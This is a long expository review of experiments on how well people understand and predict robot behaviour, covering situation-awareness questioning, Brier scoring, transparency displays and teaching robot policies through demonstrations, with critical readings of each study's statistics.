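Suppose the warehouse robot reroutes in 7 of 10 runs of the same scenario. The tester should first check whether aisle 7 was full in the other three. If so, the robot is following its rule, and the scenario needs to specify whether aisle 7 is full. If the tester can find no difference that explains the behavior, the best answer an operator can give is a probability.

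In their robot dog study, Scholtz and Bahrami had to score answers about random behaviour. Half of the students had a dog that responded to a command or button with one of four to six behaviours, chosen at random. After ten minutes of play, the students said what each of eleven interactions made the dog do. They got no points for no answer, one for naming at least one behaviour and two for mentioning some randomness, so a student could get full marks for saying "it's random" without knowing anything the dog might do. But the students were reluctant to call the dog random, and some blamed themselves for not working it out. Scholtz and Bahrami suggested adding a confidence level to the measure.

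Asking for a probability makes it easier for people to say that the robot varies. The tester can then use the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. If the operator gives a probability p that the robot will reroute, the penalty is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the robot reroutes and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. An operator who answers 100 per cent gets no penalty in the seven runs with a rerouting and a penalty of 1 in the other three, an average of 0.30. An operator who answers 70 per cent gets 0.09 seven times and 0.49 three times, an average of 0.21. Answering 50 per cent would cost 0.25. With three or more possible actions, the operator gives a probability for each, and the tester adds up the squared errors.

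More generally, if the robot reroutes with probability q, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is the operator's error. It disappears when p equals q, so operators do best by giving the probability they believe. The term q(1 − q) comes from the robot's own variability, and no operator can avoid it. Here it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which is the best score an operator can expect. For a robot that always reroutes, the same score would mean the operator put the chance of rerouting at only about 54 per cent. Testers therefore shouldn't compare raw Brier scores between a predictable robot and an erratic one.

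Scoring also requires many runs. In a single run in which the robot reroutes, the overconfident operator gets 0 and the well-informed one gets 0.09, so the overconfident operator scores better seven times out of ten. Ten runs are still too few to estimate q precisely. With 7 reroutings in 10 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 40 to 89 per cent, so the tester can't tell whether an operator who says 60 per cent is closer to q than one who says 80. With 70 in 100, the interval narrows to about 60 to 78 per cent.

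Few testers can run every scenario a hundred times. *JustRUA* (2026), a study of AI agents that control robots, ran the 23 tasks with the most variable scores on four layouts each and the other 19 on one, for a total of 111 runs. The overall score varied less than it did with three runs of all 42 tasks, which takes 126. A tester could also use most of the runs for scenarios where the robot's behaviour varies, though four runs would still give a poor estimate of the probability of a given behaviour in any one scenario.

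### How much to tell the operator

The rewritten pallet question has only one right answer, but it supplies facts that the supervisor would have to notice or work out on the job: aisle 7 is free, the robot has detected the pallet, and ten seconds have passed. A supervisor who never checks the other aisles could answer correctly and still often be surprised by the robot. Removing these details would make the test more like the job, but the question would again have several right answers.

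Some details give nothing away. No supervisor can know whether a worker will move the pallet twenty seconds from now, so the question can state that nobody will. Qu and colleagues included a similar condition in one question, "If you remain stationary". Another of their questions began "Based on its heading" and asked whether a remote-control car would cross the participant's path ahead or behind. That wording is more of a hint because it tells the participant what to look at or recall.

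Details the supervisor ought to notice can go into the simulation instead of the question. The tester makes sure aisle 7 is free and the usual screens show this, but doesn't mention it. Details the supervisor ought to know already, such as the thirty-second rule and the height of the sensor, belong only in the answer key. In a frozen simulation, the tester can then shorten the long question to something like "If nobody touches the pallet or the robot, what will the robot do first when it stops waiting?"

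A written test has no simulated warehouse to supply the missing details, but the tester can reveal them in stages. The supervisor first gets the short question about the pallet, along with "What does your answer depend on?", and only then learns that aisle 7 is free. A supervisor who asks about the other aisles at the first stage knows what to look for, though the test can't show whether they would look during a busy shift. The tester has to ask in this order because, once the supervisor has heard about aisle 7, the tester can't find out whether they would have thought of it.

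## Simulator experiments that interrupt the operator to ask about the robot

Researchers who interrupt operators to ask about a robot usually want to compare displays. The NIST team used its driving questions to assess an interface, and most later experiments have had a similar purpose. Some participants see only what the robot is doing, others also see its reasons or its forecasts, and the researchers compare how many questions each group answers correctly. They generally hope that a better display will produce more correct answers, and the evidence for this is fairly good, at least for some displays. They also hope that people who can answer the questions will work better with the robot, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

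### One list for the display and the questions

Before comparing displays, someone has to decide what they should show. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, proposed using the levels of situation awareness to make that decision. Explainable AI aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to their users. In SAFE-AI, the designer starts with a goal-directed task analysis to list what a person needs to know. The system should explain the items on the list that concern it, and a SAGAT-style test should cover the same items.

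The framework sorts explanations into three levels:

- Perception: what the system did, is doing or has decided, and the inputs it worked from.
- Comprehension: why it did so, in terms of its goals, rules and constraints.
- Projection: what it will do next, what it would do in other circumstances, or what would have to change for it to act differently.

Projection therefore includes reasoning in two directions. A forward question gives a state s and asks for the action π(s), as in "If every other aisle were full, what would the robot do?" A backward question gives an action a and asks for the states that lead to it, {s : π(s) = a}, as in "What would have to be true for the robot to call for help?" Backward questions are harder to answer completely because several states may lead to the same action. The warehouse robot calls for help when every aisle is full, but it might also call when a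 wheel jams.

Sanneman and Shah illustrate their approach with an engineer and a scientist who supervise a rover looking for water on another planet. A tester might ask the engineer for the current battery level (perception), the power needed to reach the next stop (comprehension), and whether the battery will last for the drive and the scientific work there (projection). The scientist needs to know other things, such as how the rover would classify a rock under different lighting. Two people who supervise the same robot may therefore need different tests, and a high score on one test is little evidence of a high score on the other.

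Basing the display and the test on the same list keeps the questions relevant, but a display can then raise scores just by showing the answers, as the warehouse screen that reads "rerouting in 18 seconds" would. The list can also have gaps. If the analyst overlooked pallets too low for the sensor, neither the display nor the test will cover them, and supervisors may get full marks without knowing that the robot will drive into one.

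### Watching a robot in Minecraft

*The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* reports two experiments in Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and build things. A person and a simulated robot work on a four-level house made of 89 pieces. The robot can gather wood and stone and make tools, but only the person can build, and they exchange materials through a chest. The researchers partly based their questions on an earlier version of SAFE-AI.

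The robot's policy consists of two decision trees, one for inferring what the person is doing and one for choosing the robot's own action. Each tree has two layers of yes-or-no questions that lead to one of four outcomes. Only the action tree changes as the build moves through five phases.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game without playing it. Each person saw three episodes of about ten minutes, in random order, with a different display each time:

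- No explanation, only the game as the person and the robot see it.
- A status message, a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", added to those two views.
- The decision trees, with the path currently in use highlighted, also added to the two views.

Every two minutes the researchers stopped the episode, hid the displays and asked three multiple-choice questions at each level of awareness. Perception questions included what the robot was doing and how much wood was in the chest. Comprehension questions were statements to mark true or false, such as that the robot's decisions take into account whether the human is crafting.

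The researchers drew the projection questions from a pool of six. One asked what the robot would do after its current action, "assuming the human repeats its current action", which removes one source of ambiguity. Another told participants to assume that the chest held ten pieces of wood, then asked what the human player should do to get the robot to chop more. The other four named an action, such as mining cobblestone, and asked what conditions it required. Five of the six were therefore backward questions, so the projection score measures whether people knew the conditions for an action more than whether they could name the robot's next move.

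The displays made no significant difference to perception, probably because participants could see both players' views in every condition. Both the status message (p < 0.05) and the trees (p < 0.001) improved comprehension, and the trees improved it more than the status message did. For projection, only the trees did significantly better than no explanation (p < 0.05). The researchers report no significant difference between the trees and the status message here, so a status message may still help with prediction.

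The gain in projection was also modest. The choice of display accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in projection scores after excluding stable differences between people, as calculated from the published test statistic, F(2, 94) = 4.01.

The trees helped because they contained the conditions for every action, and most of the projection questions were about those conditions. Participants still had to understand the diagram and remember it after the screen went blank, and the experiment is decent evidence that they could. It doesn't show whether they could have predicted the robot an hour later without the trees, or whether a display could help people predict a robot whose policy has billions of numerical weights and doesn't fit in a diagram with four outcomes.

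### Playing alongside the same robot

The second experiment tested whether the explanations helped people while they worked on a task. Thirty people aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft, first built the house alone. They then built it three times with the robot, once with each display, and the researchers timed them. The researchers told participants that the three robots were different, although all had the same policy. When explanations appeared, half the participants saw how the robot chose its actions, and the other half also saw how it inferred what they were doing.

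People's solo times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices. The two groups responded differently:

| Comparison of building times | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Status message against no explanation | Faster with the message | Slower with explanations, both types combined |
| Decision trees against no explanation | No significant benefit | Slower with explanations, both types combined |
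| Status message against decision trees | Faster with the message | No significant difference reported |
| More information about the policy against less | No significant difference | Slower with more |

The decision trees, which led to the best answers in the first experiment, therefore didn't help novices in the second and probably hindered experts. The participants didn't seem to notice. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, and together they rated the robot with decision trees as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations. A manufacturer who chose a display by asking users which robot they liked would probably have chosen the trees.

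The researchers think that experts lost more time reading the explanations than they gained from them, which fits the experts' slower times when they had more information. However, participants' workload ratings did not differ significantly between displays, which counts slightly against the idea that the trees overloaded people. A rating given at the end of a long build may be too coarse to capture many short distractions.

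Operators also gain less from understanding a robot that already does what they need. The researchers had tuned this robot in a pilot study with 30 people to make it highly collaborative. An expert could ignore it, keep building the house, and still find useful materials in the chest.

A simple calculation shows how a display can improve someone's answers and still slow them down. Suppose reading it takes c seconds, the information changes what the operator does with probability p, and each change saves g seconds. The average gain per look is

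pg − c

Suppose a warehouse display takes 3 seconds to read, and a better decision saves 20 seconds. A new supervisor who changes a decision after one look in four gains an average of 2 seconds per look (0.25 × 20 − 3 = 2). An experienced supervisor who changes a decision after one look in ten loses an average of 1 second per look (0.1 × 20 − 3 = −1). Both might score higher on a test with the display than without it, even though the display slows the experienced supervisor down.

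Time isn't always the right measure. If the display occasionally stops a supervisor from sending a worker into the aisle just as the robot moves off, it is worth spending a second on each look. We learn little about that benefit from the experiment, because it was set in a Minecraft house, where nobody gets hurt.

The evidence linking the two experiments is also indirect. The researchers asked no awareness questions in the second one because interruptions might have disturbed the building. This was sensible, but it means the test scores come from people who were watching, and the building times from a different group who were busy building. We don't know whether the builders learned the robot's policy from the trees, or even looked at them much. The researchers also used the data to split participants into experts and novices, and 13 novices is a small group to base advice about displays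 on.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task* (2026) compares types of explanation in a spaceflight simulator. It measures their effects on situation awareness, performance, workload, trust and preference in the same task, so the results can show whether the explanation people prefer also improves their situation awareness or performance.

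### The US Army's squad robot

The US Army has a practical interest in such displays, because soldiers may have to glance at one while moving through dangerous ground. Researchers at its research laboratory set out a model of what a robot should show in Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. Transparency here means how well an interface lets an operator understand the robot's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. The model has three levels of information:

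1. The robot's current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Its reasoning, including the constraints it takes into account.
3. Its predictions of what will happen, with the chance of success and any uncertainty.

These levels need not build on one another, unlike Endsley's. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator short of time might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasoning. They also don't expect more information to always increase trust. If a robot is unreliable, a good display should lead people to trust it less.

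The level numbers can mislead anyone who compares this work with SAFE-AI. The Army model puts a robot's planned action at level 1, while SAFE-AI puts the plan a robot is currently carrying out at level 3, because it lets a person predict the next move. A display that reads "next: aisle 7" would therefore be level 1 in the Army model, but it may be enough to answer a level 3 question in SAFE-AI. If a study finds no benefit from adding the Army model's level 3 information, people may still be able to predict what the robot will do.

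*Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) tested the model with a simulated ground vehicle that accompanies soldiers on foot. Forty-five college students watched the vehicle travel along routes on a map, 15 with each of three displays. The first display had icons for the vehicle's battery, mechanical condition, communications and perception, coloured green, yellow or red. The second added zones on the map where shelling, radio conditions or terrain might help or harm the vehicle, to show why an icon might change. The third added a prediction of the icons at the end of the route and showed which zones were uncertain.

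Each student went through six scenarios and answered eight questions three times in each, so every score below is an average over 18 answers per student.

| Question | Status only | Status and reasons | Status, reasons and predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which resources are currently green? | 92% | 86% | 87% |
| Which resources were last reduced? | 79% | 87% | 76% |
| Which resource is the least concern? | 82% | 78% | 77% |
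| How many times have you stopped to answer questions? | 63% | 73% | 68% |
| When did the current status last change? | 60% | 63% | 64% |
| How many hazard zones are visible? | 61% | 88% | 89% |
| What type of hazard did the vehicle last go through? | 37% | 79% | 81% |
| Why were the resources reduced? | 31% | 86% | 79% |

Boyce and colleagues summarise this as no significant difference between the displays, but their overall test comparing all three on four of the questions together was significant (p = 0.014). No two displays differed significantly on any one question, however, and the average scores were almost identical, at 78, 78 and 76 per cent. A comparison of the second and third displays on six questions found no significant difference (p = 0.978).

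The apparent large effect in the last three rows of the table is hard to interpret, because the status-only display did not show hazards and the correct answer for that group would have been "I don't know". Their low scores may show only that people guessed instead of admitting they couldn't tell. The researchers judged these questions unfair to that group and left them out of the three-way comparison. That was reasonable, but it removed the questions most directly about what the second display had added.

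#### Whether the display or the test was at fault

The third display differed from the others by adding predictions, but none of the eight questions required students to predict anything, such as what the vehicle would do next or which icons would be red by the end of the route. One question was about how often the student had stopped to answer questions, which is unrelated to the vehicle. Even a display that let students predict perfectly could therefore have scored no better than the others on this test.

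The display may also have been at fault. Asked which parts they had used or found useful, 12 of the 15 students with the third display named the current status icons, and none named the predicted ones. The researchers suggest making the two kinds of icon less similar. If people ignored the predictions, better questions about the future might also have shown no difference, though the designers could have learned something from that result.

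The sample was also small. With 15 people per display, the difference between two groups would have to be about one standard deviation for an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Boyce and colleagues say the work is best treated as a pilot study.

This null result is therefore very weak evidence against showing predictions. To count against a display, a test needs at least one question that the added information helps to answer, scores that leave room for improvement, and enough participants. A tester can check the questions by adding a group that learns the robot's policy thoroughly beforehand. If that group does no better than the rest, the questions are probably measuring something other than knowledge of what the robot will do.

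Other experiments with the squad robot did find differences. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people monitor the robot while also looking for threats in a virtual environment. People were more aware of the robot and trusted it more when they had displays from the higher levels of the model, with no detectable increase in workload. *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* reports that people maintained awareness best when the robot showed its planned actions, reasons and predicted outcomes together.

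These results are some evidence that transparency displays have an effect. They don't establish how much people understood, because a fuller display can raise scores just by putting more answers on the screen. It would help to know how the same people did on questions whose answers no display showed, such as what the robot would do if its planned route became blocked.

### Steering a swarm

None of the experiments above shows directly whether the people who answered the questions best also did the task best. *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) measured both in the same 31 people. A swarm is a group of robots that each act on local information without a central controller. In this study, a swarm of 20 simulated robots searched for the source of a signal. The operator received messages about hazards that the robots could not detect and marked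 those areas on a tablet for the robots to avoid. The operator could also swipe to push nearby robots in one direction.

The three types of hazard were scattered ones that appeared at random, one that moved, and one that spread like a fire. Participants did a five-minute task with each type, then repeated all three. They answered 14 questions at each of the two pauses in a task, for a total of 168 per person. Projection questions had to be about the group, such as how many robots would get close to the target or shut down after entering a hazard in the next few seconds.

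The researchers told participants to choose "I don't know" if they were unsure, whereas SAGAT testers normally encourage guessing. This keeps lucky guesses out of the scores, but it may exclude sensible estimates by cautious people. In a swarm of 20 robots, an operator might have a good idea where most are heading but not be sure enough to answer.

Performance improved between the two attempts with scattered hazards, where the median distance between the centre of the working robots and the target fell from 7.8 to 2.5 metres. It worsened with a moving hazard, where the distance rose from 2.4 to 9.5 metres, and did not change significantly with a spreading hazard. Overall awareness scores did not change significantly for any of the three, which suggests that awareness did not drive performance in a simple way.

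Comparing people with one another gives a more favourable result. In the second attempt, those with higher awareness scores tended to finish with the swarm closer to the target (the correlation between score and distance was −0.61). The correlation was also around −0.6 for perception and projection, but −0.32 for comprehension.

A correlation of that size from 31 people is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to −0.8. Wattearachchi and colleagues also concentrated on the second attempt partly because it had more significant correlations, which tends to make the relationship look stronger than it is. Good steering may also lead to better answers, rather than the other way round. Once most of the robots have gathered around the target, it is easy to say where they are and where they will be in a few seconds, so an operator who is doing well gets easier questions. A tester could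 check this by showing every operator the same recorded swarm and comparing their answers with how well they steer a live one.

### Putting the robot's path on the floor

In their search-and-rescue experiment with a robot dog, Qu and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same information. All 30 participants wore augmented reality glasses, which can draw graphics over the wearer's view of the room. Half saw the information about the dog through the glasses. The other half saw it on a phone map, and wore the glasses only so that the researchers could track their position and eye movements and show them the questions. Both displays showed where the dog was and marked the next 4.5 metres of its path with red arrows. Through the glasses, the arrows appeared to lie on the floor.

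The researchers stopped each person three times and asked six questions, three about the dog and three about the surroundings. At two of the stops, one question was "Which region of the room will the robot go to next?" At the other, participants had to say whether the dog could collide with them if they stood still.

The augmented reality display improved perception of the dog, but not comprehension, projection or any level of awareness of the surroundings. The gain in perception came mainly from one question. At the first stop, 13 of the 15 people with the augmented reality display correctly said where the dog was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. The p-value for that difference is 0.02 by the researchers' test and 0.05 by Fisher's exact test, which is safer with such small numbers.

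The lack of a difference in projection is not very surprising, because both groups had the arrows, and in a room about nine metres by seven, 4.5 metres of path is a strong hint about where the dog is going. The result suggests that moving the arrows from a phone to the floor made little difference to people's predictions. Testing whether the arrows themselves help would have required a group without them.

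The questions also had problems that the researchers acknowledge. Those at the second stop were rather easy, and at the third the dog was close enough for participants to hear where it was. Each participant answered only three projection questions about the dog, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the displays.

Eye tracking suggests why the augmented reality display did not make people more aware of the room. Phone users spent 65 per cent of their fixation time (the time their eyes rested on something) looking at the phone. People with the augmented reality display spent 35 per cent on the small map in their view and another 28 per cent on the graphics drawn over the room. Both groups spent about 30 per cent on the room itself, including the remote-control car that crossed their path and the obstacle at head height.

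## Experiments that ask people to predict a robot in new environments

In some experiments, people watch a robot in a few environments, or read an explanation of its policy, and then predict what it will do in a new environment. An operator answering a freeze probe has been following the situation for several minutes and may be able to predict the robot's next move from what they last saw on the screen. Participants in experiments with new environments can't rely on that, so they need a mental model of the robot that still works there. They see the whole layout while they answer, so they don't have to notice or remember anything about the situation.

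A tester could give a warehouse supervisor the floor plan of a different warehouse, mark a pallet on it and ask them to draw the robot's route. A wrong route would suggest that the supervisor doesn't know some part of the robot's policy, or made a mistake in working out the route. Like other written tests, this one can't replace freeze probes, because the tester tells the supervisor what the situation is.

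Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recruited 216 people for an online experiment with three small grid worlds. In the first, a delivery robot lost points for crossing mud and gained points for recharging. In the second, two kinds of floor tile carried different penalties. In the third, the robot could reduce the penalty for moving by picking up a skateboard or following a marked path. Participants watched five to seven demonstrations in each world, then drew the robot's route through six new layouts.

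The researchers told participants which features affected the robot's choices, but not how much each one counted. They also drew the mud, chargers and skateboards as plain coloured shapes, so that nobody could rely on everyday ideas about them. Knowing which features matter helps a lot, but real supervisors often don't know this. For example, the supervisor who thinks the warehouse robot recognises pallets doesn't know that an obstacle's height matters.

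### What a detour reveals

The delivery robot takes a package to its destination by the route with the lowest total penalty. Each step adds 1 to the penalty, and crossing a patch of mud adds another 3. The robot therefore goes round a single patch if doing so takes fewer than three extra steps. For example, it takes a two-step detour but drives through the mud if the detour would take four steps.

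Suppose someone has seen the robot take only the two-step detour. If the robot always picks the route with the lowest total penalty, mud must count as at least 2 extra steps, but it could count as 2.5, 3 or 50, so this person can't yet tell what the robot will do when the detour takes four steps. Many people would probably guess that it will still avoid the mud, and they would be wrong. Seeing the robot drive through mud to save four steps would then show them that mud counts as at most 4.

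Working out a robot's costs and rewards from its behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot starts with the rewards and learns the behaviour.) Lee and colleagues write the total reward of a route as w · μ. Here μ lists how many steps, mud patches and recharges the route contains, and w lists the reward weight of each. If μ* describes the route the robot took and μ describes an alternative, the demonstration implies that

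w · (μ* − μ) ≥ 0

The robot's detour has two more steps than the direct route and one less patch of mud, so the condition becomes

2w(step) − w(mud) ≥ 0

Costs are negative rewards. With w(step) = −1, the weight for mud must be −2 or lower, so mud has a cost of at least 2.

Each demonstration adds conditions like this one. Only weights that satisfy every condition are consistent with what the person has seen, so a demonstration is informative if it rules out many other weights. People can learn only the ratios between weights this way, because doubling every weight would not change the robot's choices. The delivery robot also gains 3.5 for recharging, so it will go two steps out of its way to reach a charger but not four. To predict the robot reliably, people have to learn how it trades off mud, steps and recharging.

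### Which questions are hard

Lee and colleagues also used these sets of weights to estimate how hard a question is. They compare the weights a person believes possible with the weights that would produce the robot's actual route:

difficulty = 1 / overlap

The smaller the overlap, the harder the question, because fewer of the person's beliefs would lead to the right answer. Take someone who has seen only the two-step detour and thinks that mud could cost anything from 2 to 10, with every value equally likely. (The upper limit of 10 is arbitrary.)

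| New layout | What the robot does | Mud costs that give this answer | Share of the person's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One patch, two-step detour | Goes round | 2 or more | 100% |
| One patch, four-step detour | Drives through | 4 or less | 25% |
| One patch, eight-step detour | Drives through | 8 or less | 75% |
| Three patches in a row, eight-step detour | Goes round | About 2.7 or more | 92% |

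The question about the four-step detour is by far the hardest. If the person then sees the robot drive through mud to save four steps, their estimate of the penalty for mud narrows to between 2 and 4, and that question becomes trivial. The overlap for the layout with three patches falls from 92 to 67 per cent, because the observation rules out many estimates that gave the right answer but were far too high. A question's difficulty therefore depends on what the person already knows.

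The researchers couldn't see each participant's beliefs, so they assumed that everyone had learned only whether each feature was good or bad. They used that assumption to rank the layouts by overlap, then gave each participant two easy, two medium and two hard layouts in each world. After removing four outliers, they found that participants drew an optimal route in 86 per cent of the easy tests, 71 per cent of the medium ones and 40 per cent of the hard ones.

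The measure clearly identifies questions that people find harder. But people with quite inaccurate weights can answer an easy question correctly, so the 86 per cent is weak evidence that participants had learned the weights. This also makes a test's overall score depend partly on its mix of easy and hard questions. The 40 per cent is more informative, since few people would draw an optimal route by guessing.

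Some of the errors on hard layouts may have been planning mistakes. A person who knows that mud has a weight of 3 still has to add up the weights along several routes and pick the route with the lowest total. A tester could check how common such mistakes are by telling some participants the exact weights, since any remaining errors would come from planning.

#### Demonstrations that surprise people

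The experiment also compared two ways of choosing demonstrations. The older method measured how informative a route was by comparing it with routes that deviated by one action and then returned to the robot's policy. The new method simulated what a person with plausible beliefs would expect and chose demonstrations that contradicted those expectations. For example, someone who had just seen the two-step detour might next see the robot drive straight through mud.

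With the surprising demonstrations, people drew 44 per cent of routes correctly on hard tests, compared with 37 per cent under the older method (p = 0.048). On easy tests, they drew 83 per cent correctly, compared with 90 per cent under the older method (p = 0.002). Overall, there was no significant difference between the methods.

Among participants who saw surprising demonstrations, the loss on easy tests came from those who had no gradual introduction to the features. They got 75 per cent of the easy tests right, compared with 91 per cent for those who learned about two features at a time before seeing all three together. Someone training warehouse supervisors might therefore show them unexpected behaviour but introduce one trade-off at a time. This suggestion is tentative because it rests on one experiment.

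### How wrong is a wrong route?

Scoring each route as right or wrong discards a lot of information. Suppose the robot takes the direct route, which has six steps and crosses one patch of mud, for a total cost of 9. One person predicts a ten-step detour round the mud, and another predicts a sixteen-step tour of the whole grid. Both predictions are scored as wrong, even though the first person has nearly understood the robot.

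Regret captures this difference. It is the reward of the robot's best route minus the reward of the predicted route:

regret = w · μ* − w · μ(predicted)

The ten-step detour costs 10, so its regret is 1. The sixteen-step tour costs 16 if it avoids the mud, so its regret is 7. A perfect prediction has a regret of 0.

Regret is a good measure of how well someone has learned the robot's priorities, but it can make a dangerous mistake look small. The ten-step detour is only slightly worse than the direct route by the robot's own priorities, yet it passes through a different part of the grid. A supervisor who predicts the wrong route could send a worker into the robot's path, even though the regret is low. Two routes can also tie for best, in which case predicting either gives a regret of 0, although the robot will take only one of them. A test meant to keep people out of a robot's way should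 also check whether the operator named the right aisle.

Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, used regret to compare three ways of teaching people a robot's policy. They collected data from 206 people and analysed 68 in each group. The first group only watched demonstrations. The second also took a short test after each lesson and saw the right answer if they got it wrong. The third also got further demonstrations and tests until they could apply what they had missed. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group.

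Participants then predicted the robot's route in six unseen layouts in each of two worlds. Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations only, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full method. Only the 43 per cent difference between the full method and demonstrations alone was statistically significant (p = 0.027). Most of the benefit came from the harder skateboard world, where average regret was 0.33 with the full method and 0.62 with demonstrations alone.

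These numbers depend on the scale of the weights, which the researchers set so that the squares of the weights add up to 1. A step in the delivery world is then worth about 0.21. If they calculated regret on that scale, the average regret of 0.18 in the delivery world equals a little less than one wasted step per question.

Practice may explain part of the improvement. People who took tests during the lessons had already drawn routes before the final test. Those who only watched demonstrations had not, so some of their higher regret could come from unfamiliarity with the task.

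### What people remember a day later

Most of these experiments test people within minutes of teaching them, but a warehouse supervisor, for example, has to remember the robot's policy at least until the next shift. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) included a second test 24 to 36 hours after the first. Thirty-nine people learned the policies of two robots and took the first test, and 30 of them returned for the second.

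The lessons differed only in their practice questions. One group predicted the robot's route in a new layout, and a second group also explained their reasoning. The third group saw a wrong route, explained the error, and then gave and explained the right route. The wrong routes were common mistakes by earlier participants. Teachers have had some success with having students explain errors in mathematics lessons, where the benefit often appears only in a later test.

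Narayan's results supported none of the six hypotheses, which covered correct routes, regret, the change in each between the two tests, people's ratings of how much they had learned, and mental effort. The two groups that gave explanations got slightly more routes correct on the second test than on the first, while the group that only predicted routes got slightly fewer. Narayan takes this as a sign that explaining helps people remember, but the differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.59 for correct routes and 0.23 for regret).

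The experiment was too small to be conclusive. Only 8 to 12 people per group took the second test, and Narayan estimates that a follow-up would need at least 20 per group, and perhaps 40. Five of the 13 people who had to explain their own predictions did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups. If those five had found the task hardest, the results from the remaining eight would overstate how well the method works.

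The written explanations also help test whether people reason about costs and rewards, as the difficulty measure assumes. Of the 25 people who had to give explanations, 15 mostly reasoned this way. One wrote of "testing my theory of green's value" (the recharging station was green). A few copied earlier examples instead ("I simply followed the demonstration I was given previously"). The people who reasoned about costs generally predicted better, but only one to four people used each of the other styles. The experiment also gave participants a list of the relevant features, which would encourage anyone to think in terms of costs.

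### The next action and the final goal

Drawing a whole route tests several kinds of knowledge at once. A person may know where the robot will end up but not which way it will turn first. Gu, Croft and Kulić (2024), in *Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods*, tested these separately. Their 26 participants taught a simulated robot to reach either of two goals in a grid by steering it there five times per lesson. After the first and last lessons, they predicted the robot's next action from five random positions, and which goal, if any, it would reach from five random positions.

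One group watched examples of what the robot had learned, including failures, after every lesson. The other group saw none until they had made all their predictions. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of five.

| Question | First lesson, no examples | First lesson, with examples | Last lesson, no examples | Last lesson, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
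| Final goal | 1.9 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.8 |

After one lesson without examples, people scored barely above 1.7 on the goal question, the average expected from guessing among the three options. Teaching the robot themselves had given them very little idea of where it would go.

The scores after the last lesson are harder to compare, because the two groups were predicting different robots. Everyone who saw examples ended up with a robot that reached a goal from every position, while some people in the other group ended up with one that got stuck, which is harder to predict. The scores after the first lesson are a fairer comparison, because the examples had not yet affected anyone's teaching, but the goal scores leave out six participants due to a data processing error.

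Gu and colleagues point out that several next actions may be about equally good. For example, a robot crossing the grid diagonally can go up or right first and still reach the same goal. An operator who mispredicts the first move may still understand the robot, so a tester needs to accept either answer or avoid such positions.

Knowing the next action is also a poor guide to the goal. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four programs to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different goal: collecting dots, hunting ghosts, surviving or losing a life. A hundred people saw moments from the game with an explanation of the program's decision, and were asked to identify its goal. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time.

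| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of what the program did in a similar moment during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the program expected over the next 40 time steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Picture highlighting what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

Participants who knew exactly what the program would do next could still hardly tell what its goal was. This is understandable, since a program that turns left might be escaping a ghost or heading for a dot. The expected rewards mostly helped participants identify one goal, losing a life. Only the program with that goal had negative expected rewards, so a minus sign was enough to identify it. Accuracy on the other three goals was close to chance.

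Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise its reward over time, so Towers and colleagues argue that researchers have relied too much on questions about its next action. The right question for a supervisor depends on the decision they have to make. Someone about to step into an aisle needs to know what the robot will do next, while someone planning the afternoon's orders needs to know where it will end up.

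### Predicting with an explanation

An explanation of a robot's policy can save people from inferring it from examples. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared four formats for such explanations. Their 231 participants watched a simulated car on a motorway for a minute, then watched four short clips and predicted what the car would do next in each. They then repeated the task with the policy explained as a decision tree, ordinary text, simplified text or computer code.

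All the participants were predicting the same policy. People with the decision tree got roughly one more answer right out of four than people with either kind of text, but those with little computer science experience improved more with the simplified text than with the tree.

Tambwekar and colleagues also weighted each answer by the participant's confidence c, from 0.2 to 1. A correct answer earned c points and a wrong one lost c. If q is the probability that someone is right, their expected score is

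qc − (1 − q)c = c(2q − 1)

Anyone who is more than 50 per cent sure of an answer should therefore claim full confidence. The Brier score doesn't have this problem. The tree also did better when the researchers counted correct answers, so its advantage doesn't depend on the weighting.

#### Explanations written by a language model

A learned policy may have no rules that people can read. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, therefore trained a decision tree to imitate the policy. For each decision, they gave the relevant rules from the tree to a language model, which wrote an explanation in ordinary English.

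Twenty-nine people tested the explanations in a simulated search-and-rescue task, where one robot clears rubble and another treats victims. Participants watched a robot, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again. The odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with the new explanations as with none, enough to raise someone from 50 per cent correct to 80. The new explanations did not differ significantly from a human expert's, though an experiment of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

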